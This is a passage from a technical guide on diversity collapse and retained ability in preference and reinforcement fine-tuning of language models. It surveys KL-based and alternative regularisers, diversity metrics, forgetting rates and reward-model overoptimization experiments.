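The pattern follows from the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If variety raises $p$ from 0.5% to 1% on a hard problem, the chance of solving it in 128 attempts rises from 47% to 72%. If variety halves $p$ from 20% to 10% on an easier problem, the model will still almost always solve it within 128 attempts.

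The size of the benefit is uncertain. The hard problems are a subset of the 200, so SPL's ten-point lead on GSM8K amounts to fewer than 20 problems. The best setting also differed between the two datasets, and the one that worked best on MATH did worse than plain DPO on GSM8K. When both methods used a filter against unlikely tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems.

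A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer 80% probability. On the multiple-choice tests TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the same kind of Mistral model more overconfident than it was before preference training. SPL reversed this, and higher values of $\alpha/\beta$ made the model better calibrated than it was at the start, with similar accuracy. Slocum's team plotted these results but did not report the numbers. The results are weak evidence that SPL is better than ordinary temperature, because the two are the same operation when the answer is a single letter.

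### What the KL optimum does to variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts from the log-odds of two responses at the KL optimum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

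If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. Verifiable rewards usually score correct answers equally, so if the reference model uses one correct method a thousand times less often than another, the fine-tuned model will too. Weakening the penalty does not change this ratio.

A small $\beta$ exponentially magnifies any difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.001$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. An entropy bonus used alone has the same problem.

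Two answers with different rewards are equally likely at only one value of $\beta$. In the four-response example, that value is $\beta = 1/\ln 50 \approx 0.26$ for A and D. Below it, the policy gives more probability to the answer with the higher reward, and above it, to the answer that is more likely under the reference model. A single coefficient can therefore make one pair of answers equally likely but not, in general, every pair.

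Forward KL, which many developers expect to preserve variety, does not solve this. With a penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again preserve the reference odds, and a small $\beta$ again concentrates the policy on the top score. Every answer that the reference model gives keeps some probability, but it may be very little. In the four-response example, D gets 0.16 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.82 at $\beta = 0.2$, compared with 0.03 and 0.65 under reverse KL.

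*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) disagrees, arguing that for verifiable rewards, replacing reverse KL is a neglected way to prevent diversity collapse. Both views could be right, because GX-Chen's argument concerns the optimum and most runs stop long before they reach it. Two penalties with similarly narrow optima can still produce different policies along the way.

### Adjusting the reward so that good answers tie

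GX-Chen's remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward until all the good answers have equal probability at the optimum. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good answer. In each batch, the code finds the response $z$ above the threshold that has the highest reference probability. Every other response above the threshold gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

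The second term cancels the reference model's preference for $z$. Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. If A and B both have a reward of 1 and their reference probabilities are 0.50 and 0.30, then at $\beta = 1$ B's reward becomes 1.51, which makes the two equally likely.

In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned a verifiable reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Under an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers almost equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model already favoured, but some evidently settled on 2. The KL optimum keeps the original model's odds, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, and noise in training must have contributed.

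In the second test, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts using a learned reward, then scored its answers to new prompts with a different reward model. The baseline was RLOO, a method similar to GRPO.

| Model | Training reward | Other reward model | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
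| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the other reward model's score and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so the reverse KL version's lead over RLOO in distinct answers could be chance. The forward KL version shows a clearer gain on both measures. Neither version recovered the diversity lost on the embedding measure, which compares the meanings of whole responses.

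MARA depends on the threshold separating good answers from bad ones. In the four-response example, D scores 2 and passes any threshold that A and B pass. MARA then treats D as a good answer to which the reference model gives too little probability, and at $\beta = 1$ raises its probability from 0.03 to 0.32. A larger $\beta$ does not prevent this, because the bonus for rare answers grows with $\beta$.

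### Preference matching, inverse-probability scaling and diversity rewards

Xiao's team started from the result they wanted, a policy proportional to $e^{r}$, which reproduces the split implied by a Bradley-Terry reward model. They asked which regulariser $R(\pi)$, added to the reward of each response, has this policy as its optimum. Setting the derivative to zero for a response with probability $\pi$ gives

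$$r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) + \lambda = 0$$

At the desired policy, $r$ equals $\ln\pi$ plus a constant. The middle two terms are the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\ln\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The last two terms average to constants, which leaves an entropy bonus with weight 1 and no reference model. This is SPL with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

When Xiao and colleagues used this regulariser in reinforcement learning on a learned reward, OPT-1.3B stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it chooses between at each step, was 2,344, against about 7 with a KL penalty. The larger Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of only 7.15, against 5.48 with KL. They suggest that nonsense strings, on which the reward model is unreliable, vastly outnumber meaningful ones.

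Their working version applies the entropy bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and applies a KL penalty to the rest. On Llama-2-7B, this lowered the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 nats to 1.57. That is still far from a match, since a policy that always chose an answer to which the reward model assigned a 21% probability would have the same mismatch. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254, which is consistent with the tendency of whole-response entropy to favour longer responses.

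*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy subject to a minimum level of quality. If expected reward is the measure of quality, the optimum again has the form $e^{r/\alpha}$, and the minimum determines $\alpha$. The simpler of the paper's two variants has no KL constraint, so it doesn't anchor the policy to the reference model either.

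Inverse-probability scaling divides each reward by the fraction of samples that reach the same outcome. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, added it to GRPO. Suppose 12 of 16 samples reach one correct answer and 4 reach another. Ordinary GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. After scaling, the common answer's reward is 1.33 and the rare one's is 4. The average over the 16 samples is 2, so training makes the common answer less likely and the rare one more likely.

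In the basic form of the method, the division cancels the policy's probability of sampling each outcome $o$. The average update is therefore the gradient of $\sum_o r(o)\ln\pi(o)$, an imitation loss whose target distribution is proportional to reward.

Sinha's team tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, using a verifiable reward and a KL penalty. The share of valid answers that the trained model found rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional reconstruction, and from 9.5% to 61% on logic programs. The gain depended on group size. With four samples per prompt, the model found only 18% of the causal graphs.

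They describe collapse as inevitable when training maximises expected reward, whatever the regulariser, but their proof covers only expected reward by itself. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new objective's optimum can keep several answers. The method needs outcomes that repeat. If 16 chat responses all differ in wording, each has a frequency of 1/16, and the scaling has no effect unless something first groups responses with the same meaning.

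An explicit diversity reward can group responses by meaning. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces Darling, a method that trains a classifier to judge whether two responses mean the same thing. It then multiplies each response's reward by the share of other responses in the group that differ from it. If five of eight responses make the same joke and the other three are each unique, the reward for each of the five is multiplied by 3/7 and the rewards for the other three are unchanged.

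They trained two Llama models on 10,000 chat prompts with a learned reward. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates and the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a diversity benchmark.

| Method | 8B, win rate | 8B, distinct | 70B, win rate | 70B, distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
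| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely responses | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

These are the largest gains in chat among the methods here, and quality rose along with variety. Rewarding unlikely wording, which needs no classifier, recovered less variety and lowered quality somewhat. NoveltyBench also uses a classifier of this kind, trained on the same human judgements, so it may overrate a model trained against one.

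One of Li and colleagues' examples suggests that the diversity reward can lengthen answers. A user asked for a single suggestion of where to shop for a wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The trained model named three different shops in four attempts, but explained each choice at length. Li and colleagues do not show GRPO's answers to this prompt, so the extra length may come from the reward model instead.

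Multiplication also requires positive scores. If a reward model scores a bad answer −2, producing it five times in a group of eight raises its reward to −0.86.

The table compares the methods that have a fixed optimum, using the four-response example. The second column uses a correct reward for D, and the last two columns use the inflated score of 2.

| Method | A, B, C, D with a correct reward | D when overrated | True reward when D is overrated |
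|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 0.57, 0.34, 0.08, 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| SPL, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.44, 0.40, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| MARA, $\beta = 1$, $\tau = 1$ | 0.47, 0.47, 0.07, 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Preference matching, without an anchor | 0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| Inverse-probability scaling | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Inverse-probability scaling can't use negative rewards, so its second column sets D's reward to 0. Compared with the KL penalty, all four alternatives spread probability more evenly over the two good answers when the reward is correct, but they give D at least ten times as much probability when the reward model overrates it. Darling has no fixed optimum of this kind but carries the same risk because a rare exploit keeps its full reward while common good answers lose part of theirs. MARA and inverse-probability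 scaling are therefore safest with verifiable rewards, and all of these methods need an independent quality check when the reward is learned.

### When a split is worth matching

An 80/20 split in the labels can mean that a fifth of people want something different, or that each labeller makes a mistake a fifth of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same scores in both cases. If the question is which of two drug doses is safe, a policy that matches the split gives the wrong dose one time in five. Xiao's team want the policy to match the split only for prompts with no single correct answer.

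Much of the disagreement in real datasets may be error. Labellers disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, and Slocum's team cite work that attributes much of this to random noise. If so, an $\alpha$ below 1 helps somewhat, because it sharpens the policy towards the majority, much as a vote among several labellers would. Slocum's team suggest this is one reason quality fell at high $\alpha$. A developer could test for noise by showing labellers the same pair again some weeks later. Those who hold different views will mostly repeat their choices, while those who are guessing will often change them.

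Even when the disagreement is real, matching it doesn't maximise the number of satisfied users. If users split 80/20 and each gets one answer, a policy that always gives the majority answer suits 80% of them. A policy that matches the split suits only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$, because it often gives people the answer the other group wanted, but the minority gets its preferred answer a fifth of the time instead of never. Matching makes more sense when someone will see many samples, as in brainstorming or simulating a survey. When the model can find out what a particular user wants, tailoring the answer to that user serves both groups better than any fixed split.

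## Measure diversity and retained ability

Developers have to measure diversity and retained ability directly, because the regularisers' coefficients do not determine either. Different measures can also give conflicting results, as counts of distinct answers and embedding scores did in GX-Chen's chat experiment.

### Set up the comparison

The evaluation should use prompts that were not used in training, with the same number of responses to each prompt from the reference model and every trained model. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used 500 prompts and 16 responses to each, sampled at temperature 1. Each measure should be computed separately for every prompt, since a request for a capital city allows less variety than a request for a story. When comparing two models, the standard error should come from the differences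 between their results on each prompt.

Measuring what training did to the weights requires sampling all models with the same temperature and filters. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their Olmo 3 models at a temperature of 0.6, although the pretrained model's recommended setting is 1.0. If the released product will use different settings, a second test with those settings shows what users will get.

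The prompt format can also affect measured diversity. *The Price of Format* (2025) links diversity collapse to chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. If only the trained model receives the template, comparing it with the original model mixes the effects of format and training. Testing the trained model with and without the template helps separate them.

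Length is another problem, because most diversity measures depend on it and preference training often makes answers longer. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between instruction-following models. They suspected that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, did not work on longer answers, so they based their conclusions on summaries.

### What each measure counts

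Token entropy is the easiest measure to compute, but it can stay high when a model has many ways of wording the same idea. Jin and colleagues found that entropy and response diversity were strongly correlated while they trained a mathematics model on verifiable rewards. However, entropy did not reliably predict accuracy. Its rank correlation with single-attempt accuracy ranged from −0.89 on the programming test LiveCodeBench to 0.63 on the instruction-following test IFEval. A fall in entropy is therefore a useful warning within one run, but comparing the entropy of two different models gives little indication of which is more varied or more accurate.

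Distinct n-grams measure variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the simplest version divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses by the total number. This ratio falls as responses get longer, because common phrases recur. A corrected version divides the number of different n-grams, $D$, by the number expected from $C$ random draws out of $V$ possibilities:

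$$\text{EAD} = \frac{D}{V\left[1-(1-1/V)^C\right]}$$

With $V = 1{,}000$, 100 random draws contain about 95 different items, a ratio of 0.95, and 2,000 draws contain about 865, a ratio of 0.43. The corrected score is about 1 in both cases.

Neither version measures meaning. Suppose one model's three film recommendations are "Try Casablanca", "You might enjoy Casablanca" and "How about Casablanca", and another's are "Try Casablanca", "Try Alien" and "Try Amélie". Seven of the first model's nine words are distinct, compared with four of the second model's six, so the first model scores as more diverse even though it recommends only one film.

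Embedding distance captures differences in meaning better than the n-gram score does. A separate model turns each response into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses. Karouzos and colleagues found that the two scores can move in opposite directions. On creative-writing prompts, the final Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering varied its wording more than the pretrained model did, but varied its content less. The n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

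The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. For $K$ responses, it divides the matrix of pairwise similarities by $K$, takes the entropy of the eigenvalues and exponentiates the result. With sixteen responses, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if no two are similar. But two responses with a similarity of 0.7 score only 1.53, even if a reader would consider their ideas completely different.

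Another measure uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of responses contradict or imply each other, and counts contradictions as diversity. A high score may mean the model expresses several points of view or that it is inconsistent. When Karouzos's team made reasoning models answer school maths problems without reasoning first, accuracy fell and this score rose, because the models gave more varied wrong answers.

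Counting distinct meanings comes closest to what users care about. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To count the meanings in a set of responses, the code compares each response with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

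The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 of the 100 held-out pairs, and its errors can inflate low counts. If it wrongly separated a fifth of equivalent pairs, independently each time, a model that gave one answer in ten different wordings would score about 2.0 on average instead of 1. Anyone who uses such a classifier should first run it on paraphrases of a single answer to learn what score a fully collapsed model would get.

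The usual measures miss some repetition. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even after training with methods designed to preserve diversity. The developers of those methods had tested them with wording and embedding measures. It is therefore worth reading about 20 responses to the same prompt side by side and checking for any pattern that matters to the product.

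All these measures can apply within a prompt or across prompts. If $O_i$ is the set of responses to prompt $i$ and $D$ is a diversity measure, Kirk's team define

$$\text{within} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across} = D\big(\{\text{first response in } O_i : i = 1,\dots,N\}\big)$$

A model that always gives the same suitable answer to a given question has no diversity within a prompt but plenty across prompts. Opening every reply with the same compliment reduces diversity across prompts, and testing a single prompt cannot detect this.

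### Count successes over repeated attempts

For tasks with checkable answers, developers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Drawing only $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. The standard method draws a larger number $n$, counts the correct ones, $c$, and averages over every possible choice of $k$ attempts from the $n$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

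The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. Each choice is a fair sample of $k$ independent attempts, so the estimate is unbiased. The shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$ is too low on average. With two correct attempts out of 16 and $k = 8$, the unbiased formula gives $1 - 3003/12870 = 0.77$, and the shortcut gives 0.66. The final score averages the unbiased estimates over all problems.

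Suppose two models each get 50% of problems right on a single attempt. One only ever solves the same half of the problems, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still solves 50%, and the second solves $1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$. Single-attempt accuracy cannot distinguish them, but the difference matters to a developer who can check many attempts. It also matters to one who wants to continue reinforcement learning, because on half the problems the first model would never produce a correct answer to reward.

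Pass@k suits only tasks where guessing rarely works. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%. Pass@k also ignores variety among correct answers, so a model that solves every problem by the same method each time gets a perfect score.

Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects by computing embedding distance over all 16 responses and then over only the correct ones. If diversity falls only because the model makes fewer mistakes, the distance among correct responses should hold steady. On IFEval, 83% of the fall remained among correct responses. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the coding test MBPP and less than 10% on another coding test, HumanEval. How much of a loss in diversity is real narrowing, rather than a harmless drop in mistakes, therefore depends on the task.

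Narrower answers also reduce the benefit of majority voting, which picks the most common of several final answers. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the pretrained Olmo 3 model's accuracy by 24 points but the final reasoning model's by 0.4. Most of this gap arises because the final model was already right 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the pretrained one. A fairer comparison uses two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one whose correct answers were twice as diverse gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

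### How Kirk's team compared training stages

Kirk's 2023 experiments measured what reward training adds to supervised training. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO on a learned reward, with a KL penalty towards the supervised model. They compared the model before and after PPO on corrected distinct n-grams, embedding distance and the contradiction measure.

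PPO greatly lowered the first two scores within a prompt but only slightly lowered them across prompts. The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference in either case. The team also used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, without further training. Across prompts, these selected summaries were at least as diverse as ordinary samples from the supervised model on the first two measures, so the reward model's preferences alone do not explain PPO's loss of diversity.

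They then varied the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 1. A stronger penalty generally made the summaries worse, as expected, but it also made summaries generated from the same prompt less diverse. The optimal policy under a very large coefficient would be close to the supervised model, which is more diverse, so the strongly penalised runs had evidently not reached the optimum.

Kirk and colleagues do not establish a cause. One possible cause is noise in the estimate of the penalty, which a large coefficient magnifies and which can itself lower entropy. The sweep shows that a developer cannot assume stronger KL penalties increase diversity, but it covered only one model and one task, which is too little to show that they usually reduce it.

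### Whether supervised or preference training causes the loss

Researchers have disagreed since early 2023 about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduces output diversity, when the AI safety company Conjecture published the post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained by supervised learning on highly rated samples, with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the supervised model strongly favoured 97, but the RLHF model did not. Across four such prompts, the post found no consistent loss of entropy from fine-tuning. It argued that a KL penalty should keep the model's entropy close to the original's, and that ordinary supervised training has no such penalty.

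A commenter replied that text-davinci-003 was far more repetitive in practice and kept writing rhyming, sentimental poems whatever the instructions. The commenter argued that a model could choose each word fairly freely and still end every story with a wedding party, which token entropy would barely reflect. The post's author agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure, and had also tried embeddings but gave up because they put similar completions far apart.

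The post's theoretical argument is also weak, because a KL penalty with a small coefficient allows a very narrow policy. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a later commentary, attributes the loss of diversity to preference learning and argues that this loss is visible only across many outputs, but it provides no measurements.

Later experiments separate the effects of the training stages better. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each stage in a series of models trained in a controlled setup. It found that supervised and reward-based training affect token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs differently. The 2023 dispute may therefore have continued partly because each side relied on a different kind of diversity.

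Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that supervised training can reduce the diversity of a model's outputs even without preference training. Several of their models had only been pretrained before the supervised training, so earlier preference training could not have caused the loss. They attribute it to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting prior knowledge. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports a similar loss on reasoning tasks, where supervised training raised pass@1 but quickly lowered pass@k, and later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k.

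Karouzos's measurements show why the answer depends on the training recipe. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

| Olmo 3 models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
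| Answer directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed little diversity from the reasoning models, but little remained after supervised training. The loss from a stage therefore depends on what came before it, and the differences between successive checkpoints do not show what each stage would do alone. The models in the last row avoid this problem because they skipped the other stages, but they were also much less capable, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for the final reasoning model.

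The source of the supervised data seems to matter more than the method. The reasoning models learned from the answers of only two other models. The direct-answer models started from the same supervised checkpoint as the reasoning models and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that supervised training can raise or lower the diversity of a model's outputs towards that of its target data.

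Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because supervised training on narrow data can cause most of the loss of diversity, and reward or preference training can add to it if the model's outputs are still varied. A developer can find out which stage is responsible in a particular pipeline by saving a checkpoint after each one and, if possible, also running the later stage from an earlier checkpoint.

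### What recent benchmarks can show

NoveltyBench contains 1,100 prompts to which people would give varied answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt from 20 leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8 distinct answers per prompt, GPT-4o averaged 2.9, and the small Gemma 2 2B averaged 5.7. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most models.

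Since poor answers can also be distinct, the benchmark combines variety with quality. It imagines a user who asks for another response with probability $p = 0.8$ each time, and gains nothing from a repeated idea:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{response } i \text{ is new}]\;u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of response $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10. If all ten responses repeat one answer of quality 8, the utility is 1.8. If the second response is a new answer of the same quality and the rest are repeats, the utility is 3.2. Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7 distinct answers, the most of any model tested, but its utility was only 2.8. Llama 3.1 8B gave 5.2 distinct answers and had a utility of 3.8. The quality scores come from a learned reward model, so a developer should not use the same reward model for training and for this test.

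*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed more broadly that models from different companies converge on the same answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, 25 models asked for a metaphor about time produced two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the evidence, including responses from 43 of the original study's models. The river appeared in 90% of those models' time metaphors and weaving in 3%, with many rarer comparisons making up the rest. The models did concentrate heavily on one idea, but the description of two clusters was wrong.

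The original study treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. It compared this with pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, whose similarity is typically about 0.11. By that standard, any two sensible answers to the same question would look alike. Schaeffer's team instead compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt, identifying the ideas either with a language model or by clustering the embeddings.

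| Pairs of responses | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, all pairs (original study) | 81% | 61% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language-model labels) | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 61% | 32% |

Much of the measured similarity, though not all of it, therefore comes from answering the same prompt. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that favours that comparison may simply reflect how people write. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

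They also found that embeddings can exaggerate an improvement. Asking models to write as a poet who avoids clichés nearly tripled the number of directions in which the pooled embeddings varied, from 44 to 120. Among the responses that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. A developer who reports only an embedding score might claim a large gain in variety that users would hardly notice.

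### Count the answers that training loses

Retained ability can be measured by testing the model on the same questions before and after training, using questions from areas that the reward does not cover. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) defines the forgetting rate $F$ as the share of all questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. The gain rate $G$ is the share that went from wrong to right, so the change in average accuracy is $G - F$.

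The average can therefore stay the same while a model forgets a lot. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right before training, then loses 120 of those answers and gains 120 others, its accuracy is still 70%, but the gains don't help someone who needed the lost facts.

Guessing produces some of these changes. With $m$ options per question, a model that guesses at random is wrong $m-1$ times for every time it is right. If its accuracy is $a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/(m-1)$ of all its answers. Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting that guessing alone would produce and subtract it:

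$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{m-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\; 0\right)$$

With four options and the numbers above, the correction is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 3\%$, so adjusted forgetting is 9% instead of 12%. The original model could answer about 60% of the questions without guessing, because 10 points of its 70% accuracy came from lucky guesses. Fine-tuning therefore lost 9 of those 60 points, or about 15%.

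The correction doesn't cover randomness in how the model samples its answers, which can have a much larger effect than the correction removes. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right and is tested twice with no training in between, 16% of questions will go from right to wrong on average. The correction for four options removes only 1.3 points of that. Harmon's team sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so their figures may include some of this noise. Testing the reference model twice gives a baseline for the noise. Sampling each question 16 times before and after training is better, because a fall from 14 correct answers to 5 is hard to explain by chance.

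A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon's team found models that gave a number when the test required a letter, and models that followed an answer with unrelated code. A developer should read a sample of the newly wrong answers and retest those questions with a few worked examples in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it still has the knowledge but has lost some ability to follow the format.

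The team applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of released models and 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Many mathematics answers went from wrong to right. Reasoning training from a pretrained model gave a similar pattern with larger gains. Larger models generally forgot less. These models went through different mixtures of supervised training, preference training and verifiable rewards, so the results do not isolate the effect of any one reward. The results do suggest including questions about culture and general knowledge in a test, since a set made up mostly of mathematics and logic would have missed the largest losses.

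## Measure what the regularisers cost in reward

A regulariser can lower the proxy reward, lower the true reward, or make training slower and more expensive. The training log directly shows only the drop in proxy reward, and a model with a lower proxy reward can still be better. To measure a drop in true reward, a developer needs a separate judge of quality and a fair way to compare runs.

### Three separate costs

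In the four-response example, raising the KL coefficient from 0.2 to 1 lowers the optimal policy's proxy reward by 0.70 but raises its true reward by 1.16, because the policy gives the overrated answer, D, far less often.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They asked a model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small reward model, the proxy, to pick the best of several answers. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the larger model. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the larger model. Limiting the choice to ten answers lowered the proxy score by 0.67 but gave the right answer.

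One part of a verifiable reward can also fall without harm. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, with points for correctness and format. Penalising the size of the reward's gradient slightly lowered the format score but raised accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2%.

Regularisers differ in how much computation they add. A KL penalty needs a frozen copy of the model and a pass through it for every response, and InstructGPT's imitation loss doubled its training time. The gradient penalty more than doubled the time for each update, from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each full step took about 1% longer. A regulariser that slows learning can add more time than this, because the run then needs more steps.

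### The gold-reward experiments

Collecting human ratings for every checkpoint of every run is expensive, so Gao and his co-authors replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then trained a policy with PPO on a proxy's scores alone and used the gold model to track the policy's true reward.

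The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the reinforcement learning runs:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ come from fitting the curve and have nothing to do with the coefficients of the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. $R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, in standard deviations. Setting the derivative, $\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d - \beta_{\text{RL}}$, to zero gives the peak:

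$$d^* = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*$$

If $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 0.5$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.2$, then $d^* = e^{1.5} = 4.48$, so the best KL divergence is about 20 nats, where the gain is 0.90.

| KL divergence | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

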